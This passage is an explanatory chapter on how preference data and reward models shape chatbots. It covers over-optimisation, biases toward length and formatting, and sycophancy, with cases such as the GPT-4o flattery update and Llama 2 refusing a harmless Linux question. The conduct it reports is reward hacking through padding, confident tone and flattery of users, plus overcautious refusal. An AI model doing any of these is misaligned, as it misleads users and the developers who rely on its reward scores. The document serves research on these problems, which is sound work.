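One possible defence of ordinary practice is that a rater who picks A in three quarters of contexts has a weak preference for A, which the Bradley–Terry model can represent. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences. They object that a noise model treats such a rater the same as someone who has no preference, or someone whose choice depends on the wording or order of the question.

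When people without a preference choose at random, they shrink the gap between two answers' scores but don't change which answer ranks higher. A small gap is the right result when nobody cares about the difference, as with two greetings. The developer still pays for useless ratings and gets a weaker training signal. But people with no opinion may all rely on the same cue, such as length, which would produce a systematic error.

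With constructed preferences, the average rating is a better summary of raters' views when the influences on them vary from rater to rater. If tasks arrive in random order, some raters will reach the bereaved user's question after one about debt and others after a condolence letter, and the average is a reasonable summary. If the instructions are to choose the "more supportive" answer, they push everyone towards A, and averaging doesn't remove that effect.

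Raters may split because they read the question differently. If 58% choose answer A because they took "helpful" to mean comforting, the 58% reflects how they understood the word rather than a weak preference for A. A different word in the instructions could reverse the result. The developer would do better to define the term or ask about comfort and practical help separately.

Most of this evidence comes from scores for single items, while reward models usually learn from comparisons. A rater whose scores drift by 20 points from week to week might still rank the same two answers in the same order every time. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that comparing two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task, and leave open whether filtering raters by consistency would improve a reward model.

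Repeating some comparisons would help a developer find out how much of the 27% disagreement comes from raters who contradict themselves. A rater who picks A in June and B in July for no reason isn't expressing a minority view. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds only $250 to a $5,000 job.

Repeat ratings could also resolve a dispute about whether to make raters state a preference. Wang and colleagues removed the neutral option so that raters would look harder for small differences. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" option, because a forced choice can record a preference where none exists. If raters make the same forced choice weeks later, they probably saw a difference.

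## How answers gain reward without getting better

Even if every rater is careful and every label records a firm preference, the reward model will score some answers too high and others too low, because it has learned from only a sample. Training the chatbot then makes the highest-scoring answers more likely, including some that were scored too high.

Suppose that an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error that averages zero, and that both follow a normal distribution. The expected quality of an answer with a given score is then

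average quality + (score − average score) × V_q / (V_q + V_e),

where V_q is the variance of true quality and V_e the variance of the errors. If the two are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average only 1 point better. The other point is error.

In this simple case, raising the score still improves the answers, but by less than the score suggests. Quality falls only if the errors get worse during training, which can happen because the policy moves away from the answers that raters compared. Suppose raters saw advice of 50 to 300 words, and the longer answers were usually more informative. The reward model may learn that longer is better, which is roughly right within that range. When the policy starts writing 900 words to the bereaved user, the reward model is extrapolating beyond the lengths raters saw. Raising its score past the point where real quality stops rising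 is called over-optimisation.

### The rise and fall of true reward

To measure over-optimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of answers at many stages of training, which would take a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which served as the "gold" standard. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a chatbot against a small reward model and checked the results with the gold model.

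The gold score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain R in gold score followed

best-of-N sampling: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

Here α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how much the errors reduce it later. For best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

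With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the gain is α²/(4β) = 1. The last column of the table assumes the small reward model's score rises by 1.2 per unit of d, since it rose roughly linearly in the experiments.

| Answers to choose from (N) | d | Gain in gold score | Gain in the small model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 1.42 |
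| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.40 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 2.92 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 3.80 |

A developer who saw only the last column would choose the last row, where a third of the best possible gain has gone.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and the formula correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. A larger chatbot gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. Reinforcement learning moved the chatbot much further from the starting model than best-of-N did for a similar effect, so values of d can't be compared directly between the two methods.

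One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The small reward model picked "A sponge" from 10 answers, an answer about a tornado from 100, and one about a pothole from 30,000. The gold model scored the tornado answer much lower than the sponge answer, but it scored the pothole answer higher than the sponge answer.

The gold model is fallible too, which limits what the experiment can show about people. Its labels contained no random noise, and it had the same architecture as the small models, so they may have shared some of its errors. Gao and colleagues say their main limitation is that they could not measure the gap between what raters choose and what people actually want. If InstructGPT's contractors preferred long answers regardless of quality, the gold model probably gives those answers higher scores too. Real quality could therefore start to fall while the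 gold score is still rising.

Methods such as DPO, which train without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, using GPT-4's choices in place of the gold score.

How far a developer can safely optimise also depends on the amount of preference data, and Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for that. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simplified model in which the quality of answers follows a normal distribution. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain cannot exceed

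σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a new prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The developer can do no better than pick the best of those.

If p were 1%, then 3,000 comparisons would allow a gain of at most 2.9 standard deviations, and 300,000 would allow at most 4.2. With that hundredfold increase in data, the useful KL divergence from the reference model would only roughly double, from about 4 to 9.

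They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew roughly with √(log M), as predicted. For the smallest reward model, a formula using log M fit almost as well, so the evidence for sharply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. They only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and didn't train a policy or test human preferences.

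### Length

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes exploiting style, especially length, as the most common way for a policy to gain reward without improving. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on three data sets. In one, WebGPT, people compared long answers to general questions and preferred the longer answer 55.7% of the time. That preference is weak, and it may partly reflect the extra information in longer answers. Yet among answers to the same question, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length.

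The reward model probably exaggerates raters' preference for longer answers because length is easy to learn. Raters choose answers for many reasons, most of which are hard to detect in text, and the model's predictions for most training pairs stayed close to 50%. When it made a confident prediction, right or wrong, it usually favoured the longer answer.

On one dataset, training with PPO lengthened the average answer from 100 tokens to 230. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. The share that remained was 27% for a set of synthetic conversations and 53% for technical questions.

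Researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. The judges were language models, which may favour longer answers. But choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, even though those answers were longer than the trained policy's. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty prevented padding and pushed the policy towards more descriptive text.

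The bias toward longer answers persists in some recent training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard GRPO doubled the length of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. But *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that several leading reward models now have the opposite bias. Each reward model scored a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem and a correct one, which was either concise or padded to almost three times the length. An older reward model scored the correct answer higher than the wrong one more often when the correct answer was padded, while several newer models did so less often. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward length, and apparently overcorrected.

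### Lists, bold text and a confident tone

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested which features of answers people like and which ones models overvalue, using a language model to rewrite answers so that mainly one feature changed. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers. The models tested chose the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, but the reward models among them disagreed with the human majority on only about 15%, so people evidently like lists too. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs. Across all five features (lists, jargon, vagueness, length and flattery), the presence of the feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with a reward model's (+0.36).

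A preference that raters share can still cause problems in training. A list may be the clearest way to present the benefits of exercise, but a reward model that has learned to score lists higher in general will also score bullet points higher in a reply to someone whose mother has just died.

A very small amount of data can create such a bias. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with about 71,600 pairs, removed those containing the format in question, and added a few in which the preferred answer had a list and the other didn't. The table shows how often the trained reward model favoured the formatted version of an otherwise identical answer.

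| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Favours a list | Favours bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.70% (about 500 pairs) | 77.5% | 88% |

Training a chatbot with DPO using these reward models made lists and bold text more common in its answers, even when the reward model had been trained without the added pairs. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to it being easier for a policy to add formatting to its answers than to improve their content. They also compared human choices with GPT-4's. Both favoured long answers, bold text and lists, though GPT-4 did so more strongly, and only GPT-4 favoured emojis and links.

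A confident tone also earns reward. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of answers to questions with known solutions. A reward model can reasonably score a hedged correct answer below a plain correct one, but it should still score it above a wrong one. When the correct answer was hedged, the accuracy of five reward models dropped by an average of 22.6%. All five also scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged wrong one, although the hedged answer is more honest.

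The experiment included no people, so it is less clear whether raters share this preference. Zhang and colleagues found that people tend to prefer answers with an affirmative tone, but sounding agreeable is different from hiding doubt. A reward model with these biases could score answer A higher for its length and certainty, whatever the model had learned about advice.

### Correcting one feature at a time

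The most direct way to stop rewarding length is to subtract a penalty for it from the reward. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, the reward did not rise during training on two of their three data sets. On the third, answers got shorter but lost to those from ordinary PPO. They also balanced the data so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones. For technical questions, this produced shorter answers that beat ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, however, the reward model's accuracy dropped to 52.6%, which suggests it had learned little besides length.

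More recent methods are gentler. Cao and colleagues, for example, give a smaller reward to longer winning answers. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* rescales rewards within each group of answers. This kept the average answer length at 1,178 tokens while the score on a chat benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

When a length penalty stops a policy from gaining reward through longer answers, the policy may gain it another way. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and length penalties of different strengths. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Confidence and accuracy did not change when the model was trained without the penalty, so the penalty was the cause. In DPO-type training, too, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization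 in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that correcting for length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that moves it elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The policy will write different answers once the reward changes, and the new errors may appear only in those. They recommend optimising at least two policies against the corrected reward model and reporting what happens to length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with the evidence needed to show that it works, though some may.

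Other researchers change the reward model itself:

- Fein and colleagues find the direction in the network's internal activity that separates, say, long answers from short ones, and remove it before the network calculates the score. This reduced the biases on length, hedging and the position of an answer, with little loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. It did not work well for flattery or for a liking for particular chatbots' styles, which don't correspond to a single direction.
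- Bharadwaj and colleagues add training pairs in which the rejected answer has the unwanted feature. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, mostly for vagueness and jargon. It rose slightly for lists and flattery, where the correction overshot.
- *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) restricts the reward model to a sparse set of non-negative factors. Scores became less correlated with length, and accuracy on pairs designed to mislead by style rose by 2 to 2.7 percentage points, to about 60%.
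- Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, give the reward model four measurements alongside the text: the answer's length, its toxicity, its similarity to the prompt and whether it is a refusal. On Anthropic's 2022 dialogues, their best model's accuracy rose from 72% to 83%.

Oprea and Bâra's "bias-aware" approach makes a bias easier to inspect but does not remove it. Adding length alone as an input raised accuracy from 72% to 75%, although the chosen text was only about three words longer on average. A reward model with that input can reward length itself. They tested only how well the model ranked existing pairs, so we can't infer from the higher accuracy how a policy trained against it would behave.

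### Ensembles, penalties and fresh comparisons

An ensemble is a remedy that doesn't require the developer to know which feature is at fault. It combines the scores of several reward models, for instance by taking the average or the lowest. If three models give an answer 2.0, 0.6 and 0.5, the 2.0 is probably a mistake, and taking the lowest score avoids rewarding it. But models trained on the same comparisons may all overrate length, so even the lowest score for a long answer may be too high. Fein and colleagues note that ensembles can't single out one unwanted feature, and Oprea and Bâra note that they leave blind spots a policy can still exploit.

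In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, and the penalty made the policy settle sooner. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty on WebGPT, which cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 120. These answers won only 45% of comparisons with answers from ordinary PPO. Reward rose less, and length still explained about 85% of the gain.

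Stopping training early takes no extra work, but the developer has to know when to stop. The reward model's score keeps rising after answer quality peaks, so it can't be used to find the peak. That requires a separate measure of quality, which for conversation usually means asking people to rate answers again.

Developers can also have those people compare the current policy's answers, then train a new reward model on the results. If raters see the 900-word replies and dislike them, the new model can give them lower scores. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that if the policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, the gain is β d log k higher than in a single run. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single run to d = 6, slightly past the peak, gives a gain of 1.70, while two rounds of 3 give a total of 3.36.

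This estimate assumes that distances add up and that each new reward model is as good as the last, but they tested neither assumption. A new round also does not reduce the ordinary noise in the scores or correct the raters' own biases. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies repeated rounds directly, but it too uses a gold reward model in place of people.

### Rising scores without an outside check

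*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) uses the term objective mismatch for the assumption that the reward model's accuracy, the reward the policy earns, and the chatbot's usefulness all improve together. Developers commonly take rising reward as a sign that the chatbot is improving, and use extra computing power to look for training runs in which reward rises steadily. This can produce a chatbot that earns high reward but has obvious faults. For example, one of Meta's Llama 2 models refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program.

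In mathematics, a developer who trains on a learned reward can also count correct answers, and will notice if the reward rises while the count falls. In conversation, the final test is usually another preference judgement, which often has the same biases as the reward model. When Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4 Turbo pairs of answers that differed only in bold text, it favoured the bold version 89.5% of the time. If a policy learns to add bold text, both its reward and its score from such a judge will rise.

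Trivia questions have known answers, so Lamparth and colleagues could see that their model had become less accurate, but the bereaved user's question has no known answer. If training made answer A longer, better formatted and more emphatic that she should resign, the reward model, an AI judge and a rater with five minutes might all record an improvement.

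## Approval from users and the growth of flattery

A developer could instead let the bereaved user judge the answers herself. She knows what she has saved and what she wanted from the conversation, and a thumbs-up button costs the developer almost nothing. But she rates the answer within seconds of reading it, when she knows how answer A made her feel but not how resigning would turn out. If she already wants to leave her job, she will welcome A's encouragement more than B's question about what she would live on. The developer can instruct contractors to mark down flattery, but users rate answers without instructions. And because she normally sees one answer at a time, a thumbs-up for A doesn't show that she would have liked B less.

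Training on such ratings risks making a chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or useful. Agreement isn't always sycophantic. If a user says she can't concentrate at work since her mother died, a chatbot has no reason to dispute it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, where the chatbot endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted.

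### Flattery in preference data

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when asked "Are you sure?"

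To see whether human preferences rewarded this behaviour, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's 2022 dialogues, where paid raters had played the user. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful, empathetic or concise the replies were and how well they matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃),

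where φᵢ is 1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more and 0 if neither does, and αᵢ is the weight of that feature. This is a Bradley–Terry model whose scores come from named features instead of a neural network. It predicted 71.3% of the choices it had not seen, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply raters preferred, although an authoritative tone was sometimes a better predictor. Raters also tended to prefer truthful replies. No single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but training can magnify an effect of that size. Suppose 56% of raters prefer a reply that agrees with the user to one that is otherwise equal, and the model is equally likely to give either before training. With a KL penalty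 coefficient of β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives the agreeing reply 92% of the time. If the agreeing reply were false and the other true, an equally strong preference for truthfulness would cancel this effect, provided that raters could tell which reply was true.

Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. For each one, they compared a flattering answer, which convincingly agreed with the user, against a bare correction and a correction with an explanation. Claude 2's reward model scored the flattering answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the flattering answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the flattering answer higher 45% of the time. Human raters, who had no internet access, also mostly chose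 the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The researchers used another reward model to pick each flattering answer from 4,096 attempts, which put the truthful answers at a disadvantage. But the raters did not hold the false belief themselves, and people who did might have chosen flattery more often.

### How much of it comes from preferences

Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began, so preferences could not be the only cause. Some forms increased during that training, but choosing the best of up to 32 answers with the same reward model reduced other forms.

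Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the other causes of sycophancy in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. The average score on a benchmark of social sycophancy rose from 47% after pretraining to 78% after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and was 79% after preference training. Across three benchmarks and three models, preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

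This is good evidence that a model can become sycophantic by imitation alone. It does not rule out a role for human preferences, since the example answers may come from people or chatbots that had learned to please. Yang and colleagues also did not study what happens when a developer trains on approval from live users.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, come closer to answering that question by comparing the preferences of three kinds of rater. A language model graded how strongly each reply validated a claim the user had made. Each margin below is the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more validating reply, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less validating one.

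| Data set | Who chose | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 dialogues | Paid raters playing the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for validation is weak, and much of it is for replies that rightly agree with a valid claim. But real users favoured validation most where it was least appropriate. As the stakes of the claim rose from low to high, the margin in favour of validation rose from 7.8 to 16.3 among Chatbot Arena's users and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 among Anthropic's paid raters. This fits the idea that a personal stake makes flattery more attractive. The data sets also contain different questions and answers, though, and some categories may hold little more than 100 comparisons, which would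 give the 23.4 figure a margin of error of over ten points.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI described its best-known failure of this kind in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each combining many small changes that staff had tested separately.

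The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless on their own can add up to a problem. Suppose the main reward puts answer B 0.4 above answer A, while the thumbs reward puts A 1.0 above B. If the thumbs reward makes up 15% of the total, B still scores higher, by 0.85 × 0.4 − 0.15 × 1.0 = 0.19. If another new signal with the same weight also puts A 1.0 above B, A scores higher, by 0.30 × 1.0 − 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.02. Testing either signal without the other would not have revealed the problem.

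OpenAI's offline tests of the update generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried it before launch seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI's launch process did not test for. OpenAI gave the test and trial results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update.

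The trial with users was a poor safeguard against flattery because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

OpenAI began rolling out the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI responded on Sunday by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

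OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In the later post, it committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems such as deception or personality, even when user trials look good. It also added sycophancy tests to the launch process, gave hands-on testing more weight, planned an early trial for volunteers and promised to list known limitations with each update.

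OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed only the thumbs reward, so how much that reward contributed to the sycophancy is unknown. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since measured a broad effect. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

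### Hearts, replies and moods

Meta has trained a chatbot on a different button, a heart that users of its Meta AI assistant can add to a reply. About one reply in 1,000 receives one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with the usual rewards for helpfulness and safety. They gave the heart reward a weight of 0.1 in one version of the chatbot and 0.3 in another, compared with 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

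In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, two versions of a chatbot trained to earn hearts from users received 9.7% and 28% more of them. If the starting rate was the usual one in 1,000 replies, the larger increase is about three more hearts per 10,000 replies. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and the chatbot's tone became more bubbly. When strongly optimised for hearts, it learned to end conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often give a heart to a warm goodbye. The heart reward also penalised some justified refusals, because users rarely give hearts to refusals.

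Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because users whose early conversations had more hearts were more likely to be active a week or two later. A 10-point rise in the share of replies with hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. But people may return to a chatbot because it helps them or because it flatters them, so this correlation can't show that hearts measure how much the chatbot helps.

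Developers can also learn from how users behave, without asking them for ratings. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million replies by BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot, and looked for signals in the messages that users sent next. They trained a model to predict each signal, then had BlenderBot write 20 replies and kept the one with the highest prediction. Crowdworkers compared the selected replies with ordinary ones, and GPT-3.5 checked them for undesirable behaviour.

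| Signal used to choose the reply | Wins minus losses against ordinary replies | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17% | 9% |
| User sends another message | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User's next message has 20 words or more | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| User's next message is joyful and has five words or more | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

Choosing replies that kept people talking made BlenderBot more provocative, and crowdworkers liked the results no better than before. Long messages from users were a more useful signal, although angry users can write long messages too. Unfriendliness rose from 9% to 12.5%, but these percentages seem to be shares of about 200 replies, so the increase is only about seven replies.

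Choosing replies likely to make the user's next message joyful gave the best behaviour overall, but it would work badly for the bereaved user, because few good answers to her question would have that effect. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding controversy may also discourage talk about serious matters and everyday misfortunes. They used these signals only to select among replies. Training BlenderBot on them with reinforcement learning could have produced stronger side effects.

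### Better essays and lower ratings

Users can also undervalue help because it demands effort. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Microsoft Research in which 297 people each wrote two workplace briefs with an AI assistant. One brief was about a four-day week for city employees and the other was about hybrid working at a client company. For the first brief, a randomly chosen half had to use extra panels to specify their reader and purpose, and then to choose how to break up the task, before the assistant wrote a draft. Nobody had the panels for the second brief.

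| Measure, first brief | Effect of the panels |
|---|---|
| Quality according to an AI judge (1–4) | +0.09 |
| Quality according to human raters, 52 briefs (1–4) | +0.44 |
| How helpful the writer found the AI (1–5) | −0.34 |
| How much control the writer felt (1–5) | −0.25 |
| Mental load (1–10) | +0.75 |
| Average time taken | 27.8 minutes instead of 16.4 |

The AI judge agreed only moderately with the human raters, but both rated the writing higher when participants used the panels. Participants who had used the panels also wrote slightly better second briefs, in about the same time as the others. In a survey three days later, which only about half of the participants answered, 65% of those who had used the panels could recall the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others.

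A developer who kept whichever version users found more helpful would have removed the panels. That might be reasonable, since the panels added 11 minutes for what the AI judge scored as a small improvement. But the participants gave their ratings without seeing what they would have written otherwise. Answer B has the same disadvantage, because it gives the bereaved user something to work out, and she never sees the decision she would have made after reading answer A. The experiment shows that approval can fall while results improve, but it didn't involve flattery, so it doesn't show that users reward agreement.

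### Sycophancy in 2026

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) draws on a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, or 6% after counting each user once, people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. One of Anthropic's examples of sycophancy is telling someone that quitting a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call", which is close to what answer A does.

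Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back, compared with 9% of other conversations. Users pushed back most often about relationships, where Claude also had only one side of the story. Anthropic then built artificial relationship conversations around these patterns and trained newer models on them, with another copy of Claude grading the answers against the company's written principles. In a test that continued real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6. Other changes between the two models may have contributed to the drop. The sycophancy classifier was also a Claude model, so it may have missed kinds of flattery that Claude models share.

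Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on published benchmarks, with and without an instruction to put accuracy before agreement.

| Measure | Default | Accuracy first |
|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 78% | 50% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the situation | 50% | 20% |
| Tells both people in the same conflict that they are not at fault | 25% | 19% |
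| Still answers correctly after repeated challenges | 60% | 82% |

The 78% and Anthropic's 9% don't show that OpenAI's model is more sycophantic, because Naveed and Fain used prompts that researchers had collected to reveal sycophancy, while Anthropic sampled ordinary conversations. Naveed and Fain's measure of validation also includes appropriate sympathy, so answer B's "I'm sorry about your mother" might count as validation. The comparison between the columns is more informative because it shows that a single instruction removed much of the sycophancy. This suggests that developers could reduce it with little effort if users didn't mind.

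### What users know, and when they know it

Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions with versions of the same model. On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version lower than the default by 0.78 for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. A version told to flatter heavily did no better than the default, so more flattery doesn't always raise users' approval. In a separate study with 198 people, the version used made no detectable difference to the quality of the emails participants wrote.

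The users may have had good reasons for their preferences. The accuracy-first version may have sounded cold, and the study can't separate the effect of its tone from the effect of its disagreement. Participants also gained little from its accuracy, because the policy questions had no correct answers. Han and colleagues argue more broadly that trained raters follow a developer's guidelines and may not share ordinary users' priorities. On many points, the user is plainly a better judge than a trained rater. The bereaved user knows whether an answer understood her question, whether it felt like a lecture and whether she wanted advice at all. A contractor who marks answer A down for flattery may not know that she has two years' savings and has planned to leave since spring.

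But she can't yet know whether the advice was good. Asking her to rate it again after three months would leave the judgement with her and let her base it on what happened. If she resigned and is glad she did, her new rating would correct that of a contractor who thought answer A was reckless.

Delayed ratings have their own problems. Many people won't reply. Kewenig and colleagues lost half of their participants after three days, despite offering prizes. A user's later satisfaction also depends on many things other than the chatbot, such as her landlord and her employer, and she may defend a decision because she made it. Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users stay, can be much harder to predict from individual replies.

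Because of the extra noise, a developer needs much more data. Suppose 80% of users approve of answers like A immediately and 60% approve of answers like B, but three months later the rates are 50% and 55%. By a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the developer needs about 80 immediate ratings of each kind of answer, compared with about 1,600 delayed ones. If half the users don't reply to the later request, the developer has to ask 3,200 people about each kind.

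Teaching a reward model about individual answers would take too many delayed ratings, but a company with millions of users could easily collect enough to compare two versions of a chatbot. It would assign users to the versions at random, so that outside influences such as landlords and employers balanced out on average, and ask both groups months later how their decisions had turned out. OpenAI's trial of the April update compared randomly assigned groups but relied on immediate approval. Anthropic proposes interviewing people after they have received guidance from Claude, since transcripts don't show what they did next.

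## When raters lack the knowledge to judge

Suppose a grief counsellor reads answer A, which tells the bereaved user to trust her heart if it is telling her to leave. Most readers see that the answer is kind, but the counsellor also sees that it assumes the wish to resign shows what the user really wants. Two months after a death, that wish might instead come from exhaustion or from dread of facing colleagues, and it might pass. A careful reader with no experience of bereavement could read answer A five times without noticing the assumption.

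### Why more raters of the same kind don't help

Suppose two answers are equally good except that one contains a flaw. A rater notices the flaw with probability d and then picks the sound answer. A rater who doesn't notice it tosses a coin. The chance that the rater picks the sound answer is

P = d + (1 − d)/2 = (1 + d)/2.

The last column of the table converts this into the gap between the two answers' Bradley–Terry scores.

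| Flaw | Chance of noticing it | Raters who pick the sound answer | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 90% | 95% | 2.94 |
| Hard to see | 10% | 55% | 0.20 |
| Invisible to these raters | 0% | 50% | 0 |

A policy that makes the obvious mistake can gain 2.94 by no longer making it, or 2.74 by hiding it so that raters seldom notice. If it can hide the mistake completely, either change gains 2.94. Training will then favour whichever change is easier to learn, which is often writing smoother sentences rather than giving better advice.

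The flaw can also be part of what readers like. Suppose 60% of lay readers prefer answer A because it is encouraging, but only 10% of grief counsellors prefer it. Hiring another thousand lay readers won't correct for this difference. If one rater in ten is a counsellor, A still gets 55% of the votes. The two answers tie only when counsellors make up a fifth of the raters.

Quality control can make this worse. A developer who compares each rater with the majority will flag the counsellor as unreliable, and NVIDIA's data-cleaning method would usually discard a lone counsellor's vote.

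### Confident wording and missed errors

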